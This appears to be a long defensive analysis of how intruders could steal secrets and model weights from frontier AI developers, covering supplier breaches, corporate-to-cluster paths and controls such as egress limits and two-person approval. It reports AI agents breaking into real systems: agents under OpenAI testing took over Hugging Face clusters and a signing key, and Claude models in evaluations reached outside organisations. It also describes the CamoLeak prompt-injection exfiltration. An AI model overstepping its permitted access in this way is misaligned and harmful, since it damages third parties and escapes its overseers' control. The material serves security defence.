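
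CamoLeak was a researcher's demonstration, not a theft, and GitHub stopped the attack in August 2025 by no longer letting Copilot Chat display images. Sending text one character at a time is far too slow for copying a whole codebase, but it would be fast enough for a password or an algorithmic secret of a few lines. Copilot never exceeded its user's permissions, so a stricter check on those permissions would not have helped. Blocking one way of sending data out is easier than teaching a model to recognise every malicious instruction, but an assistant that can run commands or browse the web has many others.

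### Device controls and the friction they cause

The most basic remedy is to allow access only from managed devices. LastPass gave every employee a company computer and phone and banned business use of personal devices, but it did not finish issuing the phones until the end of 2024, more than two years after the theft. Under such a rule, staff have to carry a second phone, and researchers can't try out ideas on their home computers. Managed devices also need other protections, because the attacks on OpenAI, Safe{Wallet} and the first LastPass victim all reached machines that people used for work.

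Approved-software lists let a machine run only programs that the company has checked. Such a list would have kept Plex off a work computer. It does much less to stop malicious code that runs inside an approved program. Researchers need Python, and once Python is on the list it will run any script, including a malicious one. The company can extend the list to packages by making staff install them from an internal collection, but then somebody has to maintain that collection and answer requests for new packages quickly. If the answers are slow, researchers will be tempted to work on their own computers, and attackers breached LastPass through an employee's own computer.

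Monitoring agents are programs that record what happens on a machine and report anything suspicious. Google Cloud suggests watching for a code editor that starts unexpected command-line tools, especially if they then contact a recently registered web address. The fake stock simulator contacted an address that its makers had registered two days before, so such a rule might have caught it. The agent must immediately send its records to another machine, because the intruders at both LastPass and Safe{Wallet} destroyed evidence on the laptops. Researchers also do unusual things for legitimate reasons, which can trigger false alarms, and a team that receives hundreds of these a day will start to ignore them. The agent also needs extensive rights over the machine, which makes it a valuable target, and TeamPCP's choice of security tools as targets suggests that attackers know this.

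Researchers can run untrusted code on a separate machine or in a sandbox, an isolated area of the same machine without access to their files and keys. This is probably the best protection against projects like the fake simulator, if the isolation works. The simulator was a Docker project, and Docker runs software in partly isolated containers, but the attackers still took over the laptop. Isolation is also inconvenient, because AI experiments need data, chips and often a login to another service. Each one a researcher adds to the sandbox gives malicious code something to steal.

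Some measures limit what a thief can get from an infected laptop. After the Nx attack, Google recommended replacing long-lived GitHub tokens with short-lived ones that give access only to specific repositories, and keeping tokens in an encrypted store instead of unencrypted files. These changes add little work for researchers beyond some extra logins, so there is little reason to omit them.

Package controls have more drawbacks. A team can pin a package by specifying the exact version to install, so that a new and possibly malicious version is not installed automatically. Pinning would have protected a programmer who already had a clean version of Nx, as long as the add-on used the pinned version. It does not protect someone who first installs the package while the malicious version is available. Package managers can also block installation scripts, but some legitimate packages need them.

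Another setting makes the package manager ignore any version newer than a set age, such as a few days, which gives other people time to find malware in it. Even a one-day delay would have kept out Mistral's poisoned packages, which were available for only about three hours. OpenAI had started phasing in such a delay after an earlier incident involving Axios, another open-source package, but the two infected devices did not have the new settings yet. OpenAI said those settings would have prevented the download.

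The delay also holds back security fixes. When the makers of a popular web framework disclosed a serious flaw known as React2Shell in December 2025, attackers were exploiting it within about 48 hours, and Google Cloud now advises companies to install full fixes in less than 72 hours. A company that waits a week for every new version would miss that deadline. The delay is less dangerous on laptops than on public servers, which anyone on the internet can attack as soon as a flaw becomes known. A developer can therefore keep the delay on staff machines and let the security team approve urgent fixes early, if somebody on that team has time to check that each fix is genuine.

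## Business software and outside suppliers

A frontier AI developer stores much of its corporate information on computers run by the companies that supply its chat, sales and personnel software. The developer can decide which packages its own laptops install, but it has no such control over its suppliers' computers. An intruder who finds a weakness in a supplier's product, or in the links between products, may be able to reach that information without breaking into an employee's computer.

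### How secrets and access reach suppliers

Most companies now rent their business software. The supplier runs the program and stores the data, and staff use it through a browser. This has security benefits, because the supplier can fix a flaw for every customer at once and may employ more security staff than the customer. But another company then holds the customer's information, usually in a form that its software can read.

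Sales software holds customers' names and contract terms, along with notes that may describe a model months before its release. Personnel software holds salaries and job offers, from which a rival could work out which research teams are growing. Support software collects files from customers, including the browser recordings that exposed session tokens at Okta. Chat software holds the research discussions that a thief may value most. Many companies also use meeting software that transcribes calls, so conversations that once left no record are now stored as text on a supplier's server. RAND's panel worried about someone overhearing a single phone call, but an intruder with the transcripts can search every call.

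Sometimes a company exposes this material without being attacked. Fortune (2026) was the first to report that Claude Mythos existed, after a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database.

Business products also give one another access to data. Suppose a sales manager at an AI developer signs up for a meeting assistant. The assistant needs to read the manager's calendar to know which calls to join, write to the sales system to file its notes, and post in the chat software to share summaries. Each product issues the assistant's maker an OAuth token, which lets the maker's servers exchange data with that product at any time without anyone logging in.

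The maker of a connected application has to store an AI developer's access tokens, along with those of its other customers, where its software can use them. An intruder who reaches that store can collect data from many companies at once, using requests that appear to come from an application each company approved.

AI assistants are adding more of these links. Many connect to other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers made public, but in late November they still had not fixed many of those disclosed privately. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

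### Salesloft Drift and Mixpanel

In August 2025 an intruder used tokens stolen from Salesloft, a software supplier, to take data from hundreds of companies. Salesloft's product Drift runs chat windows on customers' websites, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce, a widely used database for sales and support. Google's threat analysts reported that the intruder used Drift's tokens to export Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen.

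Salesloft traced the theft to an intruder who had entered its GitHub account months earlier, a break-in its customers could not have seen. Cloudflare, one of the victims, searched the data stolen from its customer support system and found 104 of its access tokens. The intruder also tried to use a Drift token against Okta but failed, because Okta accepted such connections only from approved internet addresses.

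An intruder can also steal a customer's data from a supplier without getting into the customer's own systems. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used its API website. In November 2025, OpenAI told customers that an intruder had exported a Mixpanel dataset containing names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said the intruder had not entered its own systems or taken chats, passwords or access keys. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November, so for 16 days OpenAI could not work out exactly whom to warn about phishing. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers.

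### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, The Washington Post reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a months-old security startup, had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. Most of what is publicly known comes from Anthropic's statements to the Post and a draft of Cathedral's report that the newspaper reviewed.

Anthropic pays outside researchers who find security flaws and report them under its rules, and Cathedral says it was working within that programme. According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to software from other companies that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. The AI agents searched the applications connected to Anthropic's internal systems for a way in, and Cathedral said they found one in less than 12 hours. Le Monde Informatique's *Des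 agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that this figure leaves out the earlier days of failed attempts.

Cathedral listed meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Those systems held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights.

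The two lists are compatible but emphasise different things. Anthropic's assurance about source code does not cover its researchers' messages to one another, and in its reported statements the company neither confirms nor denies that Cathedral reached the Slack messages. Press accounts differ on how much the agents saw. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, writes that they accessed the messages and other records, while Yildirim writes that they found paths to them. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, so it may have looked at only a few messages to prove that it could.

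Anthropic closed the routes and told federal officials. It also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article. A spokesperson said Anthropic's monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it" and that the company had cut off access the same day. The company had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

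The early detection is to Anthropic's credit, since Cloudflare took nine days to notice the intruder in its wiki in 2023. But the word "some" leaves open how much the monitoring missed, and Anthropic has not said how long the agents had been inside before it noticed them. The lack of evidence of other intruders is only as reliable as the logs and the search through them, as the Okta case showed, and the suppliers may hold some of those logs.

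Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the rules by failing to disclose everything it did inside the company's systems, while Cathedral says it followed best practice for security research. Neither has published a record of the agents' activity that would settle the matter. A company can invite strangers to attack its own systems, but it normally cannot permit them to attack a supplier's, which may hold other customers' data. It is not publicly known whether the suppliers had agreed to any testing.

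Cathedral said it had reported its findings through Anthropic's programme earlier in October and had told the suppliers about the flaws. It withheld the suppliers' names for security reasons. That is common practice until a flaw is fixed, but it means the suppliers' other customers must rely on private warnings to learn that they were at risk.

The severity of the findings is harder to judge because both companies had a stake in the argument. Cathedral wrote that its findings "should be a wake-up call for every company in America". Cathedral sells AI security tools, and at least three federal agencies have hired it. Yildirim notes that Cathedral co-founder Gavin Kliger was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, but Anthropic had its own reason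 to play the matter down because it was less than four weeks from going public.

An unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind. That description understates the resources of Cathedral, which had raised $160 million. The official's remark is also an inference about what China could do, not evidence that Chinese hackers had done it.

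Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at Cognition, which competes with Anthropic in AI coding tools, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). But he also thought the researchers had found something significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, as 凤凰网 reports.

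Neither company disputes that outsiders failed to break into a frontier developer's own software and then got into its internal systems through its suppliers' products. This is strong evidence that a developer's suppliers can be its weak point. It is much weaker evidence about the theft of research, because nobody outside the two companies knows whether the Slack messages contained an algorithmic insight or only mentioned models in passing. It is also unclear how far an intruder could have gone from the IT systems, because Anthropic has not said which systems they were. A tool that can reset logins would be far more useful to an attacker than a list of laptops.

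The role of AI is uncertain too. The agents were fast, but Anthropic's account implies that Cathedral's staff chose the target and changed tactics when the direct attack failed. A skilled person might have found the same flaws more slowly. Even if the flaws were ordinary, the speed matters to a developer's defenders, because if a supplier takes a week to fix a flaw, attackers have time for many 12-hour searches.

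### LiteLLM, Mercor and Claude Mythos

Outside contractors can also hold a developer's secrets, and some have access to its models. In spring 2026, a series of events that began with a poisoned software package reportedly helped a group of strangers use Claude Mythos. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from the machines that installed them. LiteLLM's maintainers confirmed the compromise and linked it to an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner they used when building the package. Security researchers attributed both attacks to TeamPCP, the group that later reached OpenAI's laptops through TanStack.

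A week later Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it, along with thousands of other companies. Mercor recruits specialists, such as doctors and lawyers, to write and grade material for training AI models, and several leading developers have used it. An extortion group claimed to have taken a large amount of Mercor's data. The instructions a developer gives these specialists can show what it wants its next model to learn and how it judges a good answer. A competitor might want this kind of post-training know-how. It is not publicly known which developers' instructions, if any, the thieves obtained.

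On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos without permission. The members belonged to a private community on the chat service Discord that looks for unreleased AI models. Two weeks before Bloomberg's report, Anthropic had announced that it was releasing Mythos to selected partners. The group got in that same day, according to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). To support its claim, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

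Bloomberg's account of the method relies more on an unnamed member of the group, who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors and had legitimate access to some of its systems. The group reportedly learned how Anthropic had labelled earlier models from the data stolen from Mercor, and used this to guess where to find Mythos. It also used ordinary tools for searching the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security as saying that the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name".

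Accounts differ on who the other users were. Tom's Hardware reports that the contractor's employee gave colleagues access to the model, while eWeek reports that the other users were members of the Discord community. The difference matters to a defender because colleagues might already have had some access, while strangers on Discord should have had none.

Anthropic first said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment and had found no sign of activity beyond that environment. It later reported that it had revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC. This is good evidence that the group did get in, since there had to be access to revoke, but it does not confirm Bloomberg's account of how they got in.

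The public evidence therefore firmly supports the start of the chain, from LiteLLM to Mercor, and its end, the unauthorised use of Mythos through a supplier. The connection between them rests on Bloomberg's reporting. Even if that reporting is right, the group may not have needed the Mercor data, since people who hunt for unreleased models might have guessed the label anyway. There is also no public evidence that Mercor was the supplier whose environment the group used.

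Knowing a model's name should not be enough to use it. If the supplier's environment had checked whether each user had permission to use each model, someone who guessed a name correctly would have received only an error message. The reported failure was therefore mainly in access control, and keeping the names secret would have been a poor substitute for those checks.

A security specialist named Lindner told Fortune that if a "random Discord online forum" could get access, China must already have done so. The group's access doesn't prove this, because one of its members had a contractor's login, and a foreign intelligence service would have needed to obtain one. It could probably have done that with the methods available to it, but no public evidence shows that it did.

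### What a developer can do about its suppliers

The simplest protection is to have fewer connections. A security team can list every outside application that holds a token, cancel those that nobody uses and require approval for new ones. Staff will resist, because they connect products to save themselves work. If approval takes a month, a sales manager may sign up for a meeting assistant with a personal account, and the company will have no record of it. AI assistants make connections harder to limit, because an assistant is far more useful when it can search documents and chat as well as the calendar.

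The company can limit what each worthwhile connection is able to reach. The meeting assistant in the earlier example needs access to only one manager's calendar and no old chat messages. Research staff can use a separate chat workspace that accepts no outside applications, so that a weakness in a sales tool would not expose their messages, although a flaw in the chat software itself still could. The company can also restrict tokens to approved IP addresses, as Okta did, which stops a thief who uses them from elsewhere. This fails if the thief works from inside the supplier's servers, and it is impractical for some suppliers because they connect from too many addresses.

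A company can also reduce the amount of sensitive data its suppliers hold. It can delete meeting transcripts after a few weeks, turn transcription off for research meetings and scan support tickets for pasted keys. Cloudflare found and replaced 104 tokens after the Drift theft, but an earlier search could have found them before the intruder had a copy. Deletion has drawbacks, because old records help new staff understand past decisions and the law may require a company to keep some of them.

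Contracts can require security measures, as OpenAI's do for suppliers whose staff log in to its systems. They can also set a deadline for reporting a breach, let the customer inspect the supplier's security, and require the supplier to delete data when the contract ends. A reporting deadline of a few days might have shortened OpenAI's wait for Mixpanel's data. But a small supplier may sign terms it lacks the staff to meet, and a very large one may refuse to change its standard terms for any customer. After a leak, a contract can at best provide compensation, which cannot make a training method secret again.

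Monitoring can limit the damage from unknown flaws. An application should trigger an immediate alert if it normally reads a few records an hour and suddenly exports a whole database, or if it connects from an unfamiliar network. The company needs detailed logs to detect this, and it depends on each supplier to provide them. It also needs to be able to switch a product off. After Cathedral's report, Anthropic was able to switch off the affected software because it could manage without it for a time, but few companies could go long without their chat or login service.

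Developers already had reason to examine their suppliers before the Cathedral intrusion. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each incident, during tests that involved an outside company's environment, a Claude model reached the internet and broke into another organisation's real systems. Capacity quotes Anthropic's promise of "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on". Three months later, Cathedral got in through sales and administrative software. Anthropic made the promise while discussing testing infrastructure, so it may reasonably have started with the suppliers of that infrastructure. A large company can have hundreds of others, and reviewing them all thoroughly would take years.

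A developer cannot control some risks, however carefully it chooses its suppliers. It can delay installing new software packages on its own laptops, but it cannot make a contractor like Mercor do the same unless the contract requires it and someone checks. It cannot fix a flaw in a supplier's product, and Alt Security's findings suggest that it may wait some time for the supplier to fix it. It also has little control over whom a contractor hires or what that person does with a valid login.

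The more radical option is for a developer to stop renting the software and run its own chat and document systems on a closed network. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September 2026 criticised the company's reliance on conventional business software, and argued that private companies should not be launching such powerful technology from their Slack channels. A developer that did this would have to find and fix the flaws in its systems itself, and could end up less secure than before if it lacked enough skilled staff. The effort is easier to justify for the channels where researchers discuss training methods than for the system that handles expense claims.

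## From the corporate network to the model clusters

To copy a developer's model weights, an intruder who has reached its chat and documents must still find out where the weights are, obtain the right permissions, get into the research environment and send a very large file out of it. The corporate IT systems are useful for most of these steps because staff store instructions there for doing the same things legitimately, along with many of the credentials needed.

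### The stages of an intrusion

The intruder first needs a foothold, meaning control of one account or machine inside the company, usually gained through a stolen login, an infected laptop or a supplier. The foothold may be of little use by itself, since the account or machine could belong to a recruiter who has never needed to use a training cluster.

The intruder next has to learn how the company's systems fit together. Companies document this for new staff, in pages that cover which team runs each system, how to request access and whom to ask when something breaks. The intruder at Cloudflare read wiki pages of this kind in 2023.

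The group that broke into more than two dozen companies in 2009, including Google, wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it, and how they managed the keys behind login cookies. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts, reported these details in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). An intruder who reads internal documents to find such information attracts little attention, because employees read those documents every day.

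The intruder then looks for credentials with more rights than the first account. Staff sometimes paste keys into chat messages and support tickets, and internal documents name the engineers whose accounts are worth attacking. With a suitable account and an approved device, the intruder can enter the research environment over the same encrypted connection researchers use. The intruder can also change code that an automated pipeline will run on the clusters, which doesn't require logging in to them.

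Exfiltration is the last stage, and probably the hardest for model weights because the file is so large. A thief who wants an algorithmic insight may finish much earlier, since research documents are often stored in the same place as the documents that explain the systems.

### How the chances combine

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intruder has a 50% chance of gaining a foothold, then a 40% chance of using it to obtain the necessary credentials, which includes time spent reading internal documents. The intruder then has a 30% chance of using those credentials to enter the research environment, and a 20% chance of getting the weights out before anyone stops the transfer. Each figure assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, so the chance of a complete theft is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.2%.

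A persistent attacker can try repeatedly. If 50 attempts each have a 1.2% chance of succeeding and none affects the others, the chance that all of them fail is 0.988⁵⁰, or about 55%. The attacker therefore has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

An intruder who already has a foothold starts at the second stage, which doubles the chance of success for a single attempt to 2.4%. This is the simplest argument that corporate IT is a route to the weights. The increase is modest, and most infected laptops will never lead to a stolen model, but an intruder can use an undiscovered foothold for many attempts. With the same invented figures, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 70%.

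Halving any one of the four chances halves the overall chance of theft. Spending on laptop and login security can therefore protect the weights as effectively as spending on the clusters, and it also protects the staff's written work. An intruder who wants only research documents has to get through only the first two stages, which in this example gives a 20% chance of success per attempt.

Real attempts are not independent. Defenders who notice one attempt can block similar ones, but the attacker learns too, and a map of the company's systems made during the first attempt will still be mostly accurate during the second.

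Attempts may also all depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose the 20% chance at the last stage means that one developer in five has a hole in its limits on outgoing data that any thief could use, while the other four have limits that stop everyone. A single attempt against a randomly chosen developer still has a 1.2% chance of success. But the chance that at least one of fifty attempts against that developer succeeds falls from 45% to about 19%, because repeated attempts don't help against four developers out of five. The developer with the hole is at much higher risk than the average, and it may not know that the hole exists.

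The stages can also be connected. If the credentials that the intruder gains in the second stage also open the research environment, the intruder can skip the third stage, and the chance of a complete theft rises from 1.2% to 4%. Multiplying the chances of getting past each of the four stages therefore overstates the protection when one account gets an intruder past two of them.

### The Microsoft signing key

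In May 2023 an espionage group linked to China began reading Microsoft-hosted email at organisations around the world by forging proof that it had logged in. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, signed its forgeries with a cryptographic key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for corporate or government email, but Microsoft's mail system failed to check which kind of account a key was for. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

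Microsoft keeps its signing keys in a production environment that it calls "highly isolated". According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), employees need background checks, dedicated accounts, special workstations and hardware tokens to work there, and they cannot use email, video calls or the web there. Because the corporate network allows all three, company policy forbids keys to leave production. A cautious AI developer might separate its research environment in a similar way.

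Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network two years earlier. Microsoft believes the group first compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company, before Microsoft bought the firm in April 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials and let the infected device connect. The group captured a token from the device and used it to log in as the engineer. During this intrusion, which ran from April to August 2021, the group opened documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's product for storing and sharing files, apparently looking for information about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud.

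In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation connecting the two intrusions. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the program at the moment it failed. The snapshot should not have included the key, but a software fault left it in. Staff then moved the snapshot to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where the engineer's hijacked account could have opened it. Microsoft said it no longer had logs that would show the theft, but called this the most probable route.

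The explanation was much weaker than it looked, because Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis was still a less specific version of the same explanation, that some operational error let the key out and the group reached it through the engineer's account. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer, and had not established how or when the group got the key. It also had no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion to the theft, and suspected a connection mainly because it knew of no other time Storm-0558 had been in its network.

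The case is therefore weak evidence that attackers can get from office systems to a protected environment. It does show that a group interested in signing keys thought a company's internal documents were worth months of effort. It also counts against relying on isolation alone, because the key got out somehow and Microsoft did not notice. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written, using detailed logs it paid extra for.

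A signing key is tiny, so a leak like the one Microsoft described is more plausible for a key than for a file of several terabytes. An AI developer has many small secrets that could leak in the same way, including its own keys. A developer that builds its research logins on a commercial identity provider, as OpenAI has, also depends on how well that provider protects its own keys.

The theft would have been harmless if Microsoft had retired the key in March 2021, as planned. But Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys that year after the manual replacement process contributed to a major outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. An AI developer can take the equivalent precaution by making every credential for the research environment expire, including those that software uses.

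### The path through Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular site for sharing AI models and datasets. Intruders were in its internal systems for more than four days in July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed that they were AI agents it was testing, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*.

The agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems, not its office systems. They submitted a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the software that processes users' data, which let them run their own code on one of the company's machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they then took control of the underlying computer, collected credentials for the company's cloud and clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

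According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), noze's summary of the detailed timeline the company later released, the agents got furthest by using valid credentials. Several internal systems shared one account, and a setup mistake gave that account administrator rights over multiple clusters. Stealing a single credential was therefore enough to control them all. Multiplying the chances at each stage is most misleading in a case like this, because several apparently separate barriers depended on the same credential.

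The agents also found a signing key among the secrets stored in a cluster and used it to make valid login tokens, much as Storm-0558 had done on a far larger scale. Another key they found let them join the company's private corporate network, and the next day they could reach 181 devices on it. They gained permission to change source code too, although the company's review found no unauthorised changes.

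The route ran from production into the corporate network, opposite to the direction that most worries AI developers, but the connection worked in both directions. If a developer guards the entrance to its clusters but leaves a network key on a cluster machine, an intruder in a minor test system may be able to reach its staff's computers.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions by the agents, most of which failed. Hugging Face concluded that attackers with such agents can try far more routes than before. The 30% chance of entering the research environment, one of the invented figures above, might be fair for a person who tries five routes and gives up. Software that tries thousands has a better chance, provided at least one route is open, however obscure.

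Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the intrusion as it happened. According to noze, the company did not give those alerts enough priority or connect them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

The damage was small. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets. The agents seem to have been looking for those five, so their narrow aim limited the damage more than the company's internal barriers did. Intruders who wanted to destroy data or plant a backdoor would have started from the same administrator account.

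This path is much better documented than the theft of Microsoft's key. According to breached.company (2026), four accounts had been published by late August 2026, including an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI models. The accounts agree on the technical evidence. Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, and much of what it stores is public, so the incident is better evidence about how intruders move inside an AI company than about how well the leading developers protect their weights.

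### Separated networks

Some people would argue that a corporate intrusion is harmless if the research environment is properly separate, because an intruder could not use a stolen laptop to reach it. The published cases give this view some support. The hacker who took design details from OpenAI in 2023 did not get into the systems where the company builds its AI. Cloudflare found no evidence that its intruder had reached its AI models. After Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that they had reached its weights.

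It is hard to tell how much the separation between the corporate network and the model clusters limited these intrusions. Nobody has said whether OpenAI's hacker tried to go further, and someone looking for research ideas would already have found them. Cathedral says it deliberately kept its access to a minimum. The separation may be effective, but an intrusion that never tested it is not evidence that it is.

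The weakest form of separation between the corporate network and the model clusters is network segmentation, which lets machines in one part of a network contact those in another only through a few controlled points. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists segmentation among its controls. Microsoft separates its production environment further by giving it its own accounts and workstations, and an air gap is stricter still.

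The stronger forms of separation would inconvenience researchers every hour. A researcher with a separate workstation could not paste an error message into the company chat or look up a function on the web from the same machine. Someone would also have to decide which files may move between the environments and check them, under pressure to work quickly.

Weaker forms of separation still give an intruder ways to cross between the networks. If researchers reach the clusters from their everyday laptops, with the login they also use for email, one person's open session may connect two networks that a diagram shows as separate. Administrators of a shared identity provider are an even more direct connection, because they can grant access on both sides.

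Exceptions also weaken separation over time. Engineers need to move files out for debugging, let monitoring tools in and make urgent repairs. Microsoft now forbids staff to take crash dumps out of its signing environment, but it did not in 2021. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as further work, which implies that it had some.

Developers also sell access to their models, and a model that answers questions from the public cannot run on a network with no outside connection. RAND said in 2024 that this limits how far a company can isolate its weights. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model to users under the strictest protection. A company could isolate its unreleased models and accept more exposure for the ones it sells access to, but those are often its best models.

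In 2025, it was doubtful that frontier developers' research environments were well separated from their corporate networks. Thiergart estimated from her own dealings with the companies that most could then stop a skilled individual but were still working towards stopping crime syndicates and insiders, with a few ahead of that and some well behind. Her estimate was informal and is now a year and a half old, and the companies have had strong reasons to improve since. OpenAI's 2024 account and Anthropic's 2025 account both describe environments that staff could enter from managed company devices, subject to strong checks. At such a developer, the checks make a corporate intrusion less dangerous, but it still brings an attacker closer to the model weights.

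### Limits on outgoing data

An intruder who finds the weights in the research environment still has to send them out. Developers can slow this down by limiting how much data may leave. Anthropic applies such limits, which it calls "egress bandwidth controls", to the secure environments that hold its weights. In its announcement, Anthropic described many of its more than 100 security controls as established best practice, but singled this one out as more specific to protecting weights.

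The method works because model weights are so large. At an illustrative rate of 10 megabits a second, sending one terabyte takes just over nine days, while sending a 20-kilobyte design note takes about a sixtieth of a second.

If the limit on outgoing data were a hundred times tighter, stealing the weights would take two and a half years, but stealing the note would take only 1.6 seconds. Such limits can protect the weights, but no limit that lets people work would protect the insights in the note. In most companies, the note is in the corporate IT environment anyway, where staff send attachments and join video calls all day.

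A transfer limit that makes a theft take nine days helps only if someone notices the theft in that time. Cloudflare's intruder went unnoticed for nine days, and the alert about the theft of LastPass's backups took 18 days to reach its security team. A developer therefore also needs an alarm that goes off early in a large transfer, and someone with the authority to cut the connection immediately. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being caught, even after compromising much of the company's other systems. The limits may be much tighter now.

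Anthropic reported that the work immediately improved its ability to detect intrusions, because engineers had to find out how data was leaving its systems before they could set a limit. This is believable, since a security team needs to know what normal transfers look like to recognise an unusual one.

Limiting the speed of each connection is not enough. With ten connections at 10 megabits a second each, a thief could send the same terabyte in about 22 hours, or send a model a tenth of the size over one connection in the same time. Developers also have to exempt legitimate transfers of weights, such as those to another data centre. A careful thief would look for these exemptions first, and the engineers who maintain them have probably described them in an internal document.

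A limit on outgoing data may not protect every copy of the weights. A researcher's laptop with weights on it, of the kind Thiergart mentioned in 2025, is already outside the protected environment, as is a disk that somebody carries out of the building. Partners who run a developer's models on their own computers need equivalent protection. Anthropic requires this of its partners, and its examples include logical separation, code review by several people and access approval. The examples don't include limits on outgoing data, but the list is not exhaustive, so partners may have such limits too.

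Anthropic also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and it regarded the limits on outbound data as preparation. This progression makes sense because a company that has spent a year reducing the flow of data out of an environment will have a good idea of what would break if it stopped the flow completely.

### Two-person approval

OpenAI and Anthropic both require more than one person to approve access to weights, which adds another stage to the intruder's path. In the earlier example, suppose that an intruder who reaches the research environment must also deceive an approver or take over an approver's account, and has a one in ten chance of doing so. The chance of a complete theft falls from 1.2% to 0.12%, and the chance of at least one theft in 50 independent attempts falls from about 45% to about 6%. The requirement adds only a few minutes to each request.

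The extra stage adds almost nothing against an intruder who controls the identity provider and can log in as both employees. One remedy is for the approval system to keep its own record of each approver's security key, in a place that the identity administrators cannot change. The approver's workload also matters, because someone who receives two requests a month will probably ask why a colleague needs the weights, while someone who receives 30 a day will approve the ones that look normal.

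Most access to weights does not involve a person. Training jobs write them and the public service reads them continuously through service accounts, so two people could not approve each operation. At Hugging Face, the agents got their administrator rights from a shared system account's credential, which would not have triggered an approval rule for employees.

A developer can instead control which programs may access the weights and require several people to approve any change to those programs. In 2025 Anthropic tightened the rules for code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, each change must carry a cryptographic signature that identifies who made it, and named teams are responsible for the most critical parts. An intruder who steals an engineer's session can still propose a malicious change, but a reviewer who knows the code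 has to approve it.

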